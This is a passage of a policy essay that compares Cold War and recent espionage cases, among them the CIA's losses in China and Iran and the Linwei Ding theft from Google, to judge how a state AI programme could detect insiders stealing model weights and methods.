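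The ten spied for about ten years on average, compared with about six and a half for the Soviet-bloc agents whose time as spies is known. Both groups are small and consist of famous cases, so the difference may not mean much, though it is what one would expect if spying was more dangerous in the Soviet Union.

Routine surveillance didn't provide the first lead in any of the ten cases, but those cases cover only successful spies and so leave out much of what surveillance achieved. A US government history, *Decade of the Spy*, counts more than 60 Americans whom counterintelligence arrested or neutralised in the 1980s, including people who only attempted to spy. The Pentagon research centre PERSEREC built a database of 117 American spies from 1945 to 1990 and separated those intercepted at their first attempt from those who delivered information. The FBI watched Soviet embassies, tapped their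 telephones, and sometimes sent officers posing as Russians to meet volunteers. Someone caught this way might never appear in a KGB file, in which case no source in the KGB could have named him.

PERSEREC used only unclassified data, so it probably understates how important sources were. Prosecutors seldom want to tell a court that the first tip came from a serving KGB officer. If a spy's discovery is attributed in the public record to a wiretap or a search instead, a researcher who relies on that record will also attribute it to surveillance.

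### The case for recruiting the other side's officers

James Olson, the former CIA counterintelligence chief, argues for taking the offensive because several officers of a hostile service know the identity of each American who spies for it. After Hanssen's arrest, the Justice Department's inspector general also recommended that the FBI put more money and effort into recruiting officers who were likely to know about moles. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), the inspector general's follow-up report, calls such recruits "the most valuable tool" for identifying moles. It also found that the FBI's commitment had been uneven for over two decades, ranging from a whole squad working on recruitment to very little effort.

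The FBI's chance of learning about a mole depends heavily on whether it recruits officers who are likely to know about him. Suppose ten of a service's 10,000 officers know about a particular mole. If the FBI recruited 20 officers at random, it would have about a 2% chance of recruiting at least one of the ten. If all ten worked in a department of 200, and the FBI recruited its 20 there, the chance would be about 66%. But officers in that department are also the ones a careful service watches most closely, and the ones a mole has most reason to betray.

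Even a well-placed source may know only that a mole exists. The FBI had such reports for years before it bought Hanssen's file, and still wrongly pursued Kelley. Someone who spies without giving his name, or for a service that nobody has penetrated, may be easier to find through his bank account or computer searches. Ten of the inspector general's 21 recommendations concerned internal security of this sort. Hanssen, who had kept KGB money in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, said that a serious financial disclosure system would have done the most to deter him.

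## Whether the pattern has held since the Cold War

When CIA agents began to disappear in 1985, the agency suspected the KGB was reading its communications, but it ran tests and found nothing wrong. In late 2010 its agents in China began to disappear too. The CIA again suspected both a mole and its communications. This time investigators found a former officer whom Chinese intelligence had approached and a serious fault in the communication system the agents used.

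### The losses in China

Every published figure for the CIA's losses in China comes from current and former American officials who spoke anonymously. In 2017 they told The New York Times that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Newstalk, summarising the report, said this was comparable to the number lost through Ames and Hanssen. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reported around 30 executions, including those of people close to the agents. Dorfman and McLaughlin (2018), in *The CIA's communications suffered a catastrophic compromise. It started in Iran*, reported that more than two dozen sources died in 2011 and 2012. The number of agents lost is probably between 18 and 30.

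A joint CIA and FBI task force considered whether an informant had told China about the network, CIA officers had been careless, or China had broken into the communications system. According to Foreign Policy's sources, the task force concluded that a combination of these had destroyed the network.

Some FBI agents were convinced that CIA officers in Beijing had been careless, too often taking the same routes to the same meeting places, according to passages from the Times quoted by the blog emptywheel (2017). Some officers met their sources in a restaurant where Chinese intelligence had planted microphones and recruited the waiters. Ordinary surveillance could therefore have exposed some of the sources.

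### What the court record shows about Lee

The former officer was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who left the CIA in 2007 and moved to Hong Kong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* gives the facts that he admitted or that prosecutors put before the court. In April 2010 two Chinese intelligence officers offered him $100,000 and promised to take care of him "for life". From May they sent him requests for information, mostly about the CIA, and he began to deposit large sums of cash in his bank account. In May he also wrote a document describing where the CIA would post certain officers, and the place and time of a sensitive operation.

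In August 2012 the FBI searched Lee's hotel room in Honolulu and later recovered the deleted document from a thumb drive in his luggage. He was also carrying a day planner and an address book in which he had written the true names of CIA agents. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in May 2019, and a judge sentenced him to 19 years in prison that November.

Lee admitted writing the document in response to two Chinese requests, but said he never handed it over. Prosecutors said the Chinese had paid him more than $840,000. His lawyers replied that the government had never proved that the money came from China or that he had delivered any secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-CIA officer Jerry Chun Shing Lee gets 19 years in prison*. The Justice Department's announcement of his sentence does not mention the deaths in China. Press reports link him to them. NBC News, quoted in Law&Crime's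 *'He Sold Out His Country for Money'*, cited unnamed sources who said he was suspected of causing the death or imprisonment of about 20 agents.

The timing fits, since the arrests began about six months after the Chinese approached him. But like Howard in 1985, he could probably account for at most some of the losses. Foreign Policy's sources argued that he could not explain all the damage because the CIA's compartmentation would have kept the agents' identities from him. The names in his notebooks suggest that he knew some of those identities, but the notes mostly concerned his work before 2004, and he is unlikely to have known about agents the CIA recruited after he left in 2007.

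### The fault in the communications system

The CIA often gives a new agent a temporary communications system until it is satisfied that he is not a double agent. The one it used in China ran over the internet on an ordinary computer. The CIA meant to keep it separate from the main system, which its vetted agents used, so that a false recruit could betray only the temporary one. But when the FBI and the NSA tested the temporary system, they found that an expert with access to it could also get into the main one, according to Foreign Policy's sources. Some of the temporary system's digital links led to parts of the CIA's own website.

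The CIA had brought the system over from war zones in the Middle East, where it faced less capable opponents. The Chinese apparently got in through a gap between the two systems that may have been open for only a few months.

The KGB had tried to protect Ames by making the CIA believe in a technical penetration. A similar Chinese deception is less likely here, because the Americans found the system's fault through their own tests. Former officials also thought the fault explained why the Chinese "were always pulling in the right people", but this is weaker evidence, since a mole with good documents could identify agents just as accurately. Some of the agents the Chinese identified did not actively use the system, so other methods must have exposed them.

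It is also unclear how the Chinese first got into the system. Foreign Policy gives three possibilities: the CIA may have handed the system to a double agent, Lee may have helped the Chinese identify an agent whose computer they then seized, or Chinese monitors may have noticed unusual internet traffic. A mole would have supplied the first lead only in the second case. The losses should therefore not be attributed to either a mole or surveillance, even though they were about as large as those of 1985 and 1986.

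### How one website exposed others in Iran

The method is clearer in Iran's case, because independent researchers have reconstructed it. Iran was alarmed in 2009 to find that the United States knew secrets about its nuclear programme, and it began looking for spies. Iran eventually used Google to find the websites that hid the CIA's communications, according to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018), a summary of Dorfman and McLaughlin's report.

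One of the agents was Gholamreza Hosseini, an engineer whose company had worked at the Natanz nuclear site. Schectman and Sharafedin (2022) interviewed him for Reuters after his release from prison. In 2008 a CIA officer showed him a Persian football news site called Iraniangoals.com. Typing a password into its search bar opened a hidden message window. Iranian security officers arrested him at Tehran airport in late 2010, on his way to meet the CIA in Bangkok. He chewed and swallowed a memory card before they questioned him, but they seemed to know everything already.

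The researchers' findings suggest how Iran could have got from one such site to many agents:

1. It obtained one site, perhaps from a double agent or from a computer it had seized.
2. It looked at the site's code, which anyone could do by right-clicking on the page. The search bar carried the label "password", and other parts of the code contained the words "message" and "compose", which a football news page had little reason to include.
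3. It searched for other sites with the same features. The CIA had bought web hosting in bulk, so many of the sites also had consecutive numerical addresses, like houses on a street.
4. It waited to see who in Iran visited those sites. This turned a list of websites into a list of people.
5. It investigated the visitors, for example by checking their foreign travel and their access to secrets.

The researchers could do the first three steps years later using archived pages. Reuters reported more than 350 such sites, at least two dozen of them apparently meant for Iranians. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, started from a single site, and its *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) gives a final total of 885, in at least 29 languages and aimed at 36 or more countries. Citizen Lab thought a "motivated amateur sleuth" could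 have done the same while the sites were online.

The CIA had given each site to only one agent, so that the capture of one would not endanger the others. But the sites shared a design, so finding one could expose every agent, as a mole with access to all the files could. Suppose 100 agents each have their own site, and a hostile service has a 1% chance per year of finding any given site independently. If the sites have nothing in common, the CIA loses one agent a year on average. If any one site leads to all the others, the CIA has a 63% chance of losing all 100 agents in the first year (1 − 0.99^100).

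A contractor named John Reidy had noticed the weakness years earlier, but nobody acted on his report, and he lost his job in 2011, according to the National Security Archive (2018). The CIA did not fully realise what had happened until 2013. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that Iran had probably told China about the flaw by then. China may have told Russia, where several CIA sources suddenly broke off contact at about the time of the losses in China.

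Still, the websites did not cause all the losses in Iran. Reuters interviewed six Iranians who had been in prison for spying, and only Hosseini said he had used one. Another, Mohammad Aghaei, had gone to the American consulate in Istanbul in 2011 to ask the CIA to support an Iranian dissident financially. The CIA officer he met wasn't interested in that, but asked him to gather information on the Quds Force, the overseas arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The CIA had known for about a year that Iranian operatives were watching the building, but it told him to bring his information there. Iran arrested him that December, and an interrogator told him the Iranians knew about his visits. If Aghaei's account is accurate, surveillance of the consulate gave Iran its first lead.

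The CIA also considered many of these agents unimportant. Former officers told Reuters that the agency gave the mass-produced sites to people who were not fully vetted or had limited access to secrets, and built custom equipment for its best agents. The Iranian cases are therefore weak evidence of how a state catches the most valuable spies. The Chinese cases are more relevant because the fault there opened a path from the temporary system to the one for vetted agents.

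### Moles and former staff since 2010

Western services have continued to produce traitors. When the court sentenced Lee, the Justice Department said it had convicted three Americans, all former members of the US intelligence services, of spying for China in just over a year. Kevin Mallory, another former CIA officer, got 20 years (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*). The FBI arrested a third former CIA officer, Alexander Ma, in August 2020 after he told an undercover FBI employee that he had helped pass secrets to China (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Conspiracy*). These cases don't establish that the men caused the losses in China, but hostile services evidently still consider former staff worth paying.

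The best-known recent case in Europe is Carsten Linke, a section head in the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. *Indictment Filed on Counts of Suspected Treason* (2023), from the federal prosecutor (Generalbundesanwalt), alleges that in September and October 2022 Linke printed nine secret documents or photographed them on his screen, and that a businessman, Arthur E., took them to the Russian security service, the FSB, in Moscow. An FSB officer also sent back a list of questions, which Linke is accused of answering. The FSB allegedly paid Linke at least €450,000 and Arthur E. at least €400,000.

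There is still no verdict. According to *Wenn es vor Gericht hoch her geht* (Stöber, 2026), the trial began in Berlin on 13 December 2023, and the court has scheduled hearings until the end of June 2027. Part of the trial is secret, so the public may never learn exactly how much damage the BND suffered.

German police arrested Linke on 21 December 2022, about three months after he allegedly supplied the first documents. Data from a Western intelligence service helped to expose him, according to a Der Spiegel report cited by Babel. That would resemble the Cold War cases in which the first lead came from inside the other side's service, though the data could have come from an intercepted message rather than a person. He is also accused of selling documents about a technical intelligence project. A conviction would not show that Germany lost any agents because of a mole.

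A much larger German case may follow. In October 2026 a judge ordered August Hanning, who led the BND from 1998 to 2005, into pre-trial detention on suspicion of working for foreign intelligence (ntv's *Ex-BND-Präsident Hanning kommt in U-Haft* (2026)). Police also arrested his former head of cabinet, Manfred D., whom prosecutors accuse of obtaining classified BND documents and selling them to Hanning since 2010 (Euronews' *Former BND chief's aide held as Germany's biggest spy scandal widens* (2026)). No court has convicted either man. If the accusations are true, the arrangement lasted up to 16 years, longer than Ames spied for Moscow.

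### The CIA's warning of 2021

In 2021 the CIA's counterintelligence centre sent every CIA station a top-secret cable about the number of agents the CIA was losing. The centre had looked at dozens of cases over several years in which foreign services had killed, arrested or probably identified an agent, according to a Times report carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The countries hunting the CIA's sources included Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan.

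As reported, the cable mostly blamed the CIA's own habits. Case officers used poor methods, trusted their sources too readily, underestimated foreign services and recruited people too quickly. The cable called this putting "mission over security". The agency encouraged this behavior by promoting case officers for recruiting agents and seldom for discovering that an agent was false.

The newspaper also reported that foreign services were using biometric scans, facial recognition, artificial intelligence and hacking to track CIA officers and discover whom they met. It mentioned Lee and Monica Witt, a former US Air Force sergeant who defected to Iran. American prosecutors charged Witt in 2019 with giving Iran information. Some officials thought Americans like Lee and Witt had helped expose agents. But the newspaper didn't report how many of the dozens of cases were due to each cause, so its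 account doesn't show whether moles or surveillance exposed more agents.

### Phones, cameras and purchased data

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) gives more detailed evidence about "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the large-scale collection and analysis of data to connect people with places, events and each other. The data includes call logs, phone locations and card payments, according to HSToday's *Sinaloa Hack of FBI Phone Part of ‘Existential’ Tech Surveillance Threat*. The auditors wrote that such surveillance had already disrupted FBI operations and threatened the safety of FBI sources.

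The audit describes a 2018 case in which a hacker working for a drug cartel got hold of an FBI official's call logs and phone location in Mexico City, then used the city's cameras to follow him and see whom he met. The cartel intimidated some of the people it identified this way and killed others, according to a summary by Particle News. These people were potential informants and witnesses rather than well-placed spies in a government, but the cartel found them without a mole in the FBI. A state can presumably do the same more easily in its own capital.

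After the CIA's losses in China, its officers there went back to older methods, including secret meetings in person, because they no longer trusted the internet. Those meetings avoid the risk of a faulty website, but they expose the case officer and the agent to surveillance cameras.

### Whether surveillance now finds spies by itself

Location data is most useful when a service already knows either the case officer or the agent. Suppose a city has ten million people, all carrying phones, and about 200 of them are near a known case officer at any given time. If people moved at random, there would be about a 0.4% chance that anyone would be near him at two unrelated places, so anyone who appeared near him twice would be worth investigating. But people share offices and commuting routes, so there would be many more coincidences, and a trained agent would leave his phone at home. The service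 could still repeat the comparison for months and use cameras as well as phones.

Spies are much harder to pick out without knowing whom they meet. Suppose ten of the ten million people are spies, and an AI system flags 90% of spies and one in a thousand loyal people. The system would flag nine spies and about 10,000 innocent people. If the service instead ran it on 20,000 officials with access to important secrets, and all ten spies were among them, it would flag nine spies and about 20 innocent people, few enough to investigate individually. Such a search could work only if the system were that accurate, and nobody has published accuracy figures for a real one.

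None of the cases above clearly involves a computer picking a spy out of the population. Iran used a website and surveillance of a consulate, and the cartel used an FBI official's phone. The Chinese may have noticed suspicious internet traffic, but this is only one of three possible explanations. A state would keep such a system secret, just as it keeps its moles secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no such system exists. Cameras, biometrics and AI analysis seem mainly to speed up investigations that already have a lead.

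However, that lead now has to come from a mole less often than it apparently did in 1985. The host country can usually guess which embassy staff are intelligence officers, and it can now record much of what they do. The KGB needed a team on the right street at the right time, which is why Tolkachev could meet his case officers more than twenty times. If Moscow had kept years of searchable camera footage, the KGB could have identified one of those officers in 1985 and then reviewed all his earlier meetings.

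## What this implies for a state AI programme

A state AI programme is a project to build the most capable AI systems that a government owns or directs. Its secrets would include the design of its computing clusters, its training methods and the weights of its models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model himself if he has enough computers. The Cold War cases suggest an argument about how such a programme could catch spies:

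1. Strict internal security missed well-placed insiders for years.
2. Sources inside the opposing service exposed many of them.
3. A state AI programme's power to catch spies would therefore lie partly in the state's foreign intelligence service, outside the programme's own walls.

Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea of a state AI programme to a wide audience in his June 2024 manifesto, *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had dismissed him, allegedly for leaking, after he criticised its security in an internal memo. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), he predicted that as AI approached superintelligence, Washington would consider measures ranging from locking down the private labs to nationalising their research.

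Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, come closest to making the argument above. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They want any national project to be part of an "offensive counterintelligence" effort from the start. That effort would include disrupting rival states' AI projects, and the Cold War cases don't show whether this would work. They do support the narrower step of recruiting foreign intelligence officers who know who the moles are.

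### How well the premises hold

Internal security missed some important insiders for years. Tolkachev went undetected for more than seven years at a secret Soviet institute, and Hanssen for 21 years at the FBI. But these men are famous because they went undetected for so long, so their cases may not be typical. Internal security also limited what some insiders could take. The library's pass rule, for example, limited what Tolkachev could take.

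Sources inside the opposing service gave the first lead in roughly half to 70% of the best-known spy cases on each side. Such sources are hard to recruit on demand, as the CIA and FBI found after 1987, so a government that founded an AI programme next year would have to rely mainly on those it already had. Nobody outside the US government knows how well the CIA has replaced the agents it lost in China around 2011.

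The conclusion also depends on three assumptions that the Cold War cases cannot establish. Somebody in a foreign service must know about the thief, the warning must arrive while it is still useful, and the programme must be better placed than a private lab to receive it. The best-documented theft from an AI company is a good test of the first assumption.

### What Linwei Ding took and how Google found out

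Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that was looking for a chief technology officer. That same month he began copying confidential documents. He pasted text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account.

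According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files this way. They described Google's custom AI chips, the machines and network cards built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads the first files |
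| 2 May 2023 | He uploads the last of the main batch |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files while in China, and Google notices |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he isn't leaving, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| About 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, suspends his access and finds the earlier uploads |
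| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his house, a day before his flight to Beijing |

Ding's thefts went undiscovered for just over 19 months, even though he was not a careful spy. In one of his slides, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" a Google computing platform. While he was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge in California to make it seem he was in the office. Google had a system for detecting when an employee's badge and internet address were in different places, but The Wire China reports that the system did not flag the mismatch.

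Google's investigator relied on Ding's signed statement and closed the case. The batch he was asking about included information on Google employees, so the company mainly worried that Ding might poach his colleagues. Three weeks later, somebody outside Google, who has not been publicly identified, told the company about the presentation. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but the trial evidence described by The Wire China suggests the company would have let him fly home without that tip. Under the rules this report uses for Soviet agents, the case counts as a denunciation.

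In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related charges of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, as the charge requires (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the theft convictions stand, but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

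On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

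### Whether computer logs make foreign sources unnecessary

A Soviet institute used sign-out cards and a librarian to track who took documents. Google's main logging system recorded about three trillion data points a day about its employees' activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads logged six million events a day. A state AI programme could record at least as much, so perhaps it could find spies among its own staff.

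Google's logs provided strong evidence of what Ding had done, but no useful first lead. He had evaded the monitoring software by copying and pasting text, which removed the authors' names and folder locations that the software used to recognise confidential documents. Once Google knew about the presentation, it could reconstruct a year of his uploads within days, whereas the KGB had to watch Filatov for months.

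The volume of data was probably a problem too. A filter that wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 of those six million events would produce 60 false alarms a day, or about 22,000 a year. Investigators would have to settle most of them quickly, perhaps with a video call and a signed statement.

AI has weakened this excuse. A system that can compare every alarm with badge records and travel bookings should do much better than Google's investigators did in 2023. It could easily notice that Ding's badge was in California while his laptop was in China. A careful mole would be harder to catch, especially one who helped build the monitoring system or who, like Hanssen, could check whether anyone suspected him.

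Logs and technical limits work best for weights, because the files are enormous and few people need a complete copy. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the programme's outgoing connections could carry only one megabit per second in total, sending out the whole file would take at least 185 days. A thief who got only a tenth of the weights would have almost nothing, whereas a tenth of Tolkachev's film was still very valuable. Someone could still carry out a disk, so the programme would also have to search people at the door.

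A training method might fit on one page or in a researcher's memory, as the names of agents did for Howard and Hanssen. Limits on outgoing data would not stop a researcher from passing it on. Sources inside foreign intelligence services are therefore likely to matter more for protecting ideas than for protecting model weights.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has produced the best-known work on securing weights, including a scale of five security levels. The highest level is meant to withstand attacks by states, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) leads a task force on what labs would need to reach it, according to IST's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*. No company has publicly shown that it can withstand such attacks.

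### Thieves whom no foreign service has on file

A CIA source inside Chinese intelligence would probably never have heard of Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give it secrets. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone.

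But other people in China knew about him. Around early December 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that he planned to set up a large platform there for training AI models. A recruiter, a start-up incubator and several investors had also heard about his work at Google. The incubator published his biography, which named Google, the day after his presentation. Anybody who read Chinese technology news and checked his name against a list of Google's employees could have caught him almost five weeks before Google did.

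The foreign information that would help catch thieves of this kind is in company registers, job applications and conference programmes, and much of it is public. A state agency could collect it systematically, but a large company could also do so without using spies.

The Cold War figures can be adjusted for such thieves. If half of the serious thieves in an AI programme worked for a foreign intelligence service, and foreign sources supplied the first lead for 50% to 70% of those spies who were caught, foreign sources would account for about 25% to 35% of all the thieves caught. This assumes that both groups were caught equally often. The half is a guess, but the argument is only that the power to catch spies lies "partly" in foreign intelligence, and a quarter would be enough for that.

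Finding moles would not stop distillation, a way of copying a model without an insider. One company puts huge numbers of questions to another's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blamed three Chinese companies for 24,000 fraudulent accounts that held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*). A state programme could largely avoid distillation by not selling access to its best models.

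### When a single theft is enough

Polyakov did his damage over decades, so the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal by catching him after five years instead of 25. But a mole who copies a model's weights may do most of his damage in one afternoon.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) called prosecutions such as Ding's "fundamentally reactive", because the authorities catch the spies only after they are inside. The same complaint applies to foreign sources. The ten Western traitors discussed earlier spied for about ten years on average before anyone exposed them, which corresponds to a yearly risk of exposure of roughly 10%. At that rate, a mole who started work two years before the programme finished its most important model would have only a 19% chance of being caught in time (1 − 0.9²), and one who started six months before would have about a 5% chance.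 Even these figures are too high, because the average leaves out traitors whom nobody ever caught.

This seems to be the best objection to the argument. How much it matters depends on how quickly weights lose their value. If a programme produces a much better model every six months, a thief has to keep stealing, and catching him after his first theft protects the later models. But if the stolen model is good enough to do AI research by itself, the thief's country might not need to steal another.

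Learning of a theft after it has happened also helps a government decide how fast to develop AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the United States has to discount its lead over China by the chance that China will steal the weights. If a source in Beijing reported that China already had them, the United States would not get them back, but it would stop relying on a lead it had lost.

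Sources can sometimes warn of a theft before it happens, because a service usually tells its moles what it wants. In 1989 the KGB gave Ames nine pages of questions. A Western source who saw a similar list about an AI programme could report that the service had a mole there and which secrets he had not yet delivered. This would be the most valuable kind of warning, but it requires a source close to the people who run the mole. The CIA seldom had such a source in time, as Ames's record shows.

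### What government ownership would add

The United States has begun to give private labs some of this help. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, and promised to work with AI companies to identify such copying (AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026)). The memo also committed the government to sharing intelligence with the AI companies.

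In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, mock attacks, and better protection for data centres. None of this requires the government to own a lab. The public does not know how much agencies have told the companies.

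A state programme would probably get better warnings about spies on its staff, because the most useful warnings can endanger the sources behind them. If a lab dismissed an engineer soon after he met his Chinese case officer, Chinese intelligence would try to find out who had known about the meeting. Agencies may therefore give a private company only a vague alert and share the engineer's name only with people who hold security clearances. But a private company can employ cleared staff, as defence contractors do, so this advantage comes more from clearances than from state ownership.

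Agencies also need to know a lab's secrets to recognise when they have been stolen. The FBI could not identify Pelton's voice until it knew which agency to ask. Similarly, an analyst who found an unfamiliar training method in a Chinese document would need help from someone who knew the labs' work to tell whether it was stolen, and from which lab. Harris and Harris argue that China may sometimes know more about a lab's latest advances than the American government does, because American agencies do not spy on American companies. A state programme would close that gap for its own research, as would a private lab that trusted a few officials with the details.

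Compulsory vetting would have made the clearest difference in Ding's case. He was not an American citizen, and the United States normally gives clearances only to citizens, so he would probably never have seen the documents. But the citizenship rule would also keep out a lot of talent. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the researchers in leading American labs are Chinese nationals.

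They also worry about American citizens with family or money in China. Vetting on that basis would put many loyal people under suspicion, and investigators do not always drop a mistaken suspicion, as Brian Kelley found. American prosecutors brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed, before the Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022. Howard, Ames and Hanssen were all Americans who had passed the government's vetting.

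A state programme could also make thieves easier to punish. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), argues that timing, and even a thief's ineptitude, can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign government. Prosecutors can avoid this problem if the documents are classified, because taking classified papers home is a crime whoever the thief wanted to help. Jerry Chun Shing Lee got 19 years, although his lawyers said the government had never proved that he delivered anything. Lee, unlike Ding, had dealt with Chinese intelligence officers, so the cases are not equivalent, but a sentence of just under a year is unlikely to deter a professional.

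Again, the government could do this without owning anything. Arnold proposes that it classify the most dangerous models and the methods for building them, and require federal clearances for the people who work on them. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary. He also wants the FBI's counterintelligence division to work closely with the NSA. A bill in Congress would ask the NSA to write a security guide for the labs.

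The cost of security is a better reason for the state to be involved. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that labs which pay for enough security to stop China's best hackers risk falling behind their competitors (IFP 2025). It suggests "Special Compute Zones", in which the government would help companies build secure data centres. A state programme would not have to compete with other American labs, so it could accept slower progress for the sake of better security.

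Whether it would choose to be is less certain. The CIA gave up its bag searches, and Tolkachev's institute its pass rule, because they inconvenienced staff. The managers of a state programme under pressure to beat China would also have reason to excuse their best researchers from tiresome rules.

### More people and a new place for a mole

Forethought expects a single Western project to be harder to steal from than any one of several, because it would have more money, fewer separate systems to defend and better access to government security. But it would also attract stronger attacks, perhaps earlier, and if it grew large enough it would have more people and buildings for an enemy to target. Forethought is uncertain whether the advantages would outweigh these risks, and thinks the government could instead provide or require good security at several projects.

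The effect of size is easy to underestimate. In the table, one in 2,000 people hired with ordinary checks is a mole, and strict vetting halves that rate.

| Arrangement (figures invented) | People with access | Chance of at least one mole |
|---|---|---|
| Three private labs with ordinary checks | 3,000 | 78% |
| One state programme with strict vetting | 5,000 | 71% |
| The same programme, plus officials who oversee and advise it | 7,000 | 83% |

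Vetting helps, but in this example adding 2,000 officials more than cancels the benefit. The figures also don't account for how much each mole can see. A mole in one of three labs sees roughly a third of the work, or less if the lab divides up its share. An official who oversees a single programme might see nearly everything, as Ames did when he headed the CIA's counterintelligence branch.

Relying on the CIA to protect the programme would create another danger. While a mole in a private lab can betray the lab, a mole in the office that passes the CIA's warnings to an AI programme could betray the sources of those warnings, leaving nobody to expose the other moles. Ames may have protected Hanssen in this way.

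The programme's managers might not notice that this had happened, because they would just stop receiving warnings. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of a mole among their staff, and that good sources would report him 60% of the time. If they hear nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 29% (0.2 ÷ 0.7). But if a mole in the CIA has betrayed all the sources, they would hear nothing whether or not they had a mole, so the chance is still 50%. A mole in the intelligence service can therefore make the programme careless, especially if it puts a lot of trust in foreign intelligence.

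The obvious precaution is to send the programme only what it needs, such as the name of an engineer to watch, and keep the source's identity within a small group at the CIA. This would lose some detail and might cause occasional mistakes, but the trade-off seems reasonable. Forethought's best guess is that centralising into a single project would be harmful, mainly because it would give one organisation too much power, and better spy-catching would not solve that problem.

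### How China protects its own AI work

Moles in the West probably led the KGB to most of the spies it arrested in 1985 and 1986. If China's secrets are safe from Western spies for a similar reason, their safety depends partly on what Chinese intelligence can learn in Washington and London.

The evidence that China catches spies by penetrating Western intelligence services is weaker than the evidence that the Soviet Union did. Moles may explain only some of the CIA's losses in China, and China can watch its cities far more closely than the KGB could watch Moscow. Most published work on AI security is about stopping China from stealing American secrets, so it is of little help on this question.

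NSPM-11 makes the question more pressing because it requires the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. American agencies will presumably try to recruit people who know what Chinese labs are doing. A list of those recruits would be one of the most valuable things a Chinese mole could steal, perhaps more valuable than anything in Ding's thousand files.

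The benefit of guarding the list depends on how good Chinese surveillance is. The next table shows the chance that a source lasts five years, with and without an extra 10% yearly risk that someone on the Western side gives him away.

| Yearly risk from Chinese surveillance (invented) | With leaks from the West | Without leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 59% |
| 30% | 10% | 17% |

Stopping the leaks improves a source's chances by about 70% in both rows. But if surveillance is very good, most sources fail anyway, so a Western service with ten sources would keep, on average, less than one extra source for the full five years. With weaker surveillance, it would keep more than two extra sources.

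Those few people could also affect how safely the United States develops AI. Forethought argues that the larger the American lead, the less reason the United States has to race, and the more easily it can slow down when its models become dangerous. Washington can act on that only if it knows roughly how far ahead it is. If China eliminates its sources in Chinese labs, Washington may assume the worst and cut corners on safety to stay ahead. A Western service that wants to prevent this has to protect the way it communicates with its sources as carefully as their names, since the CIA appears to have lost agents in China through failures in both.
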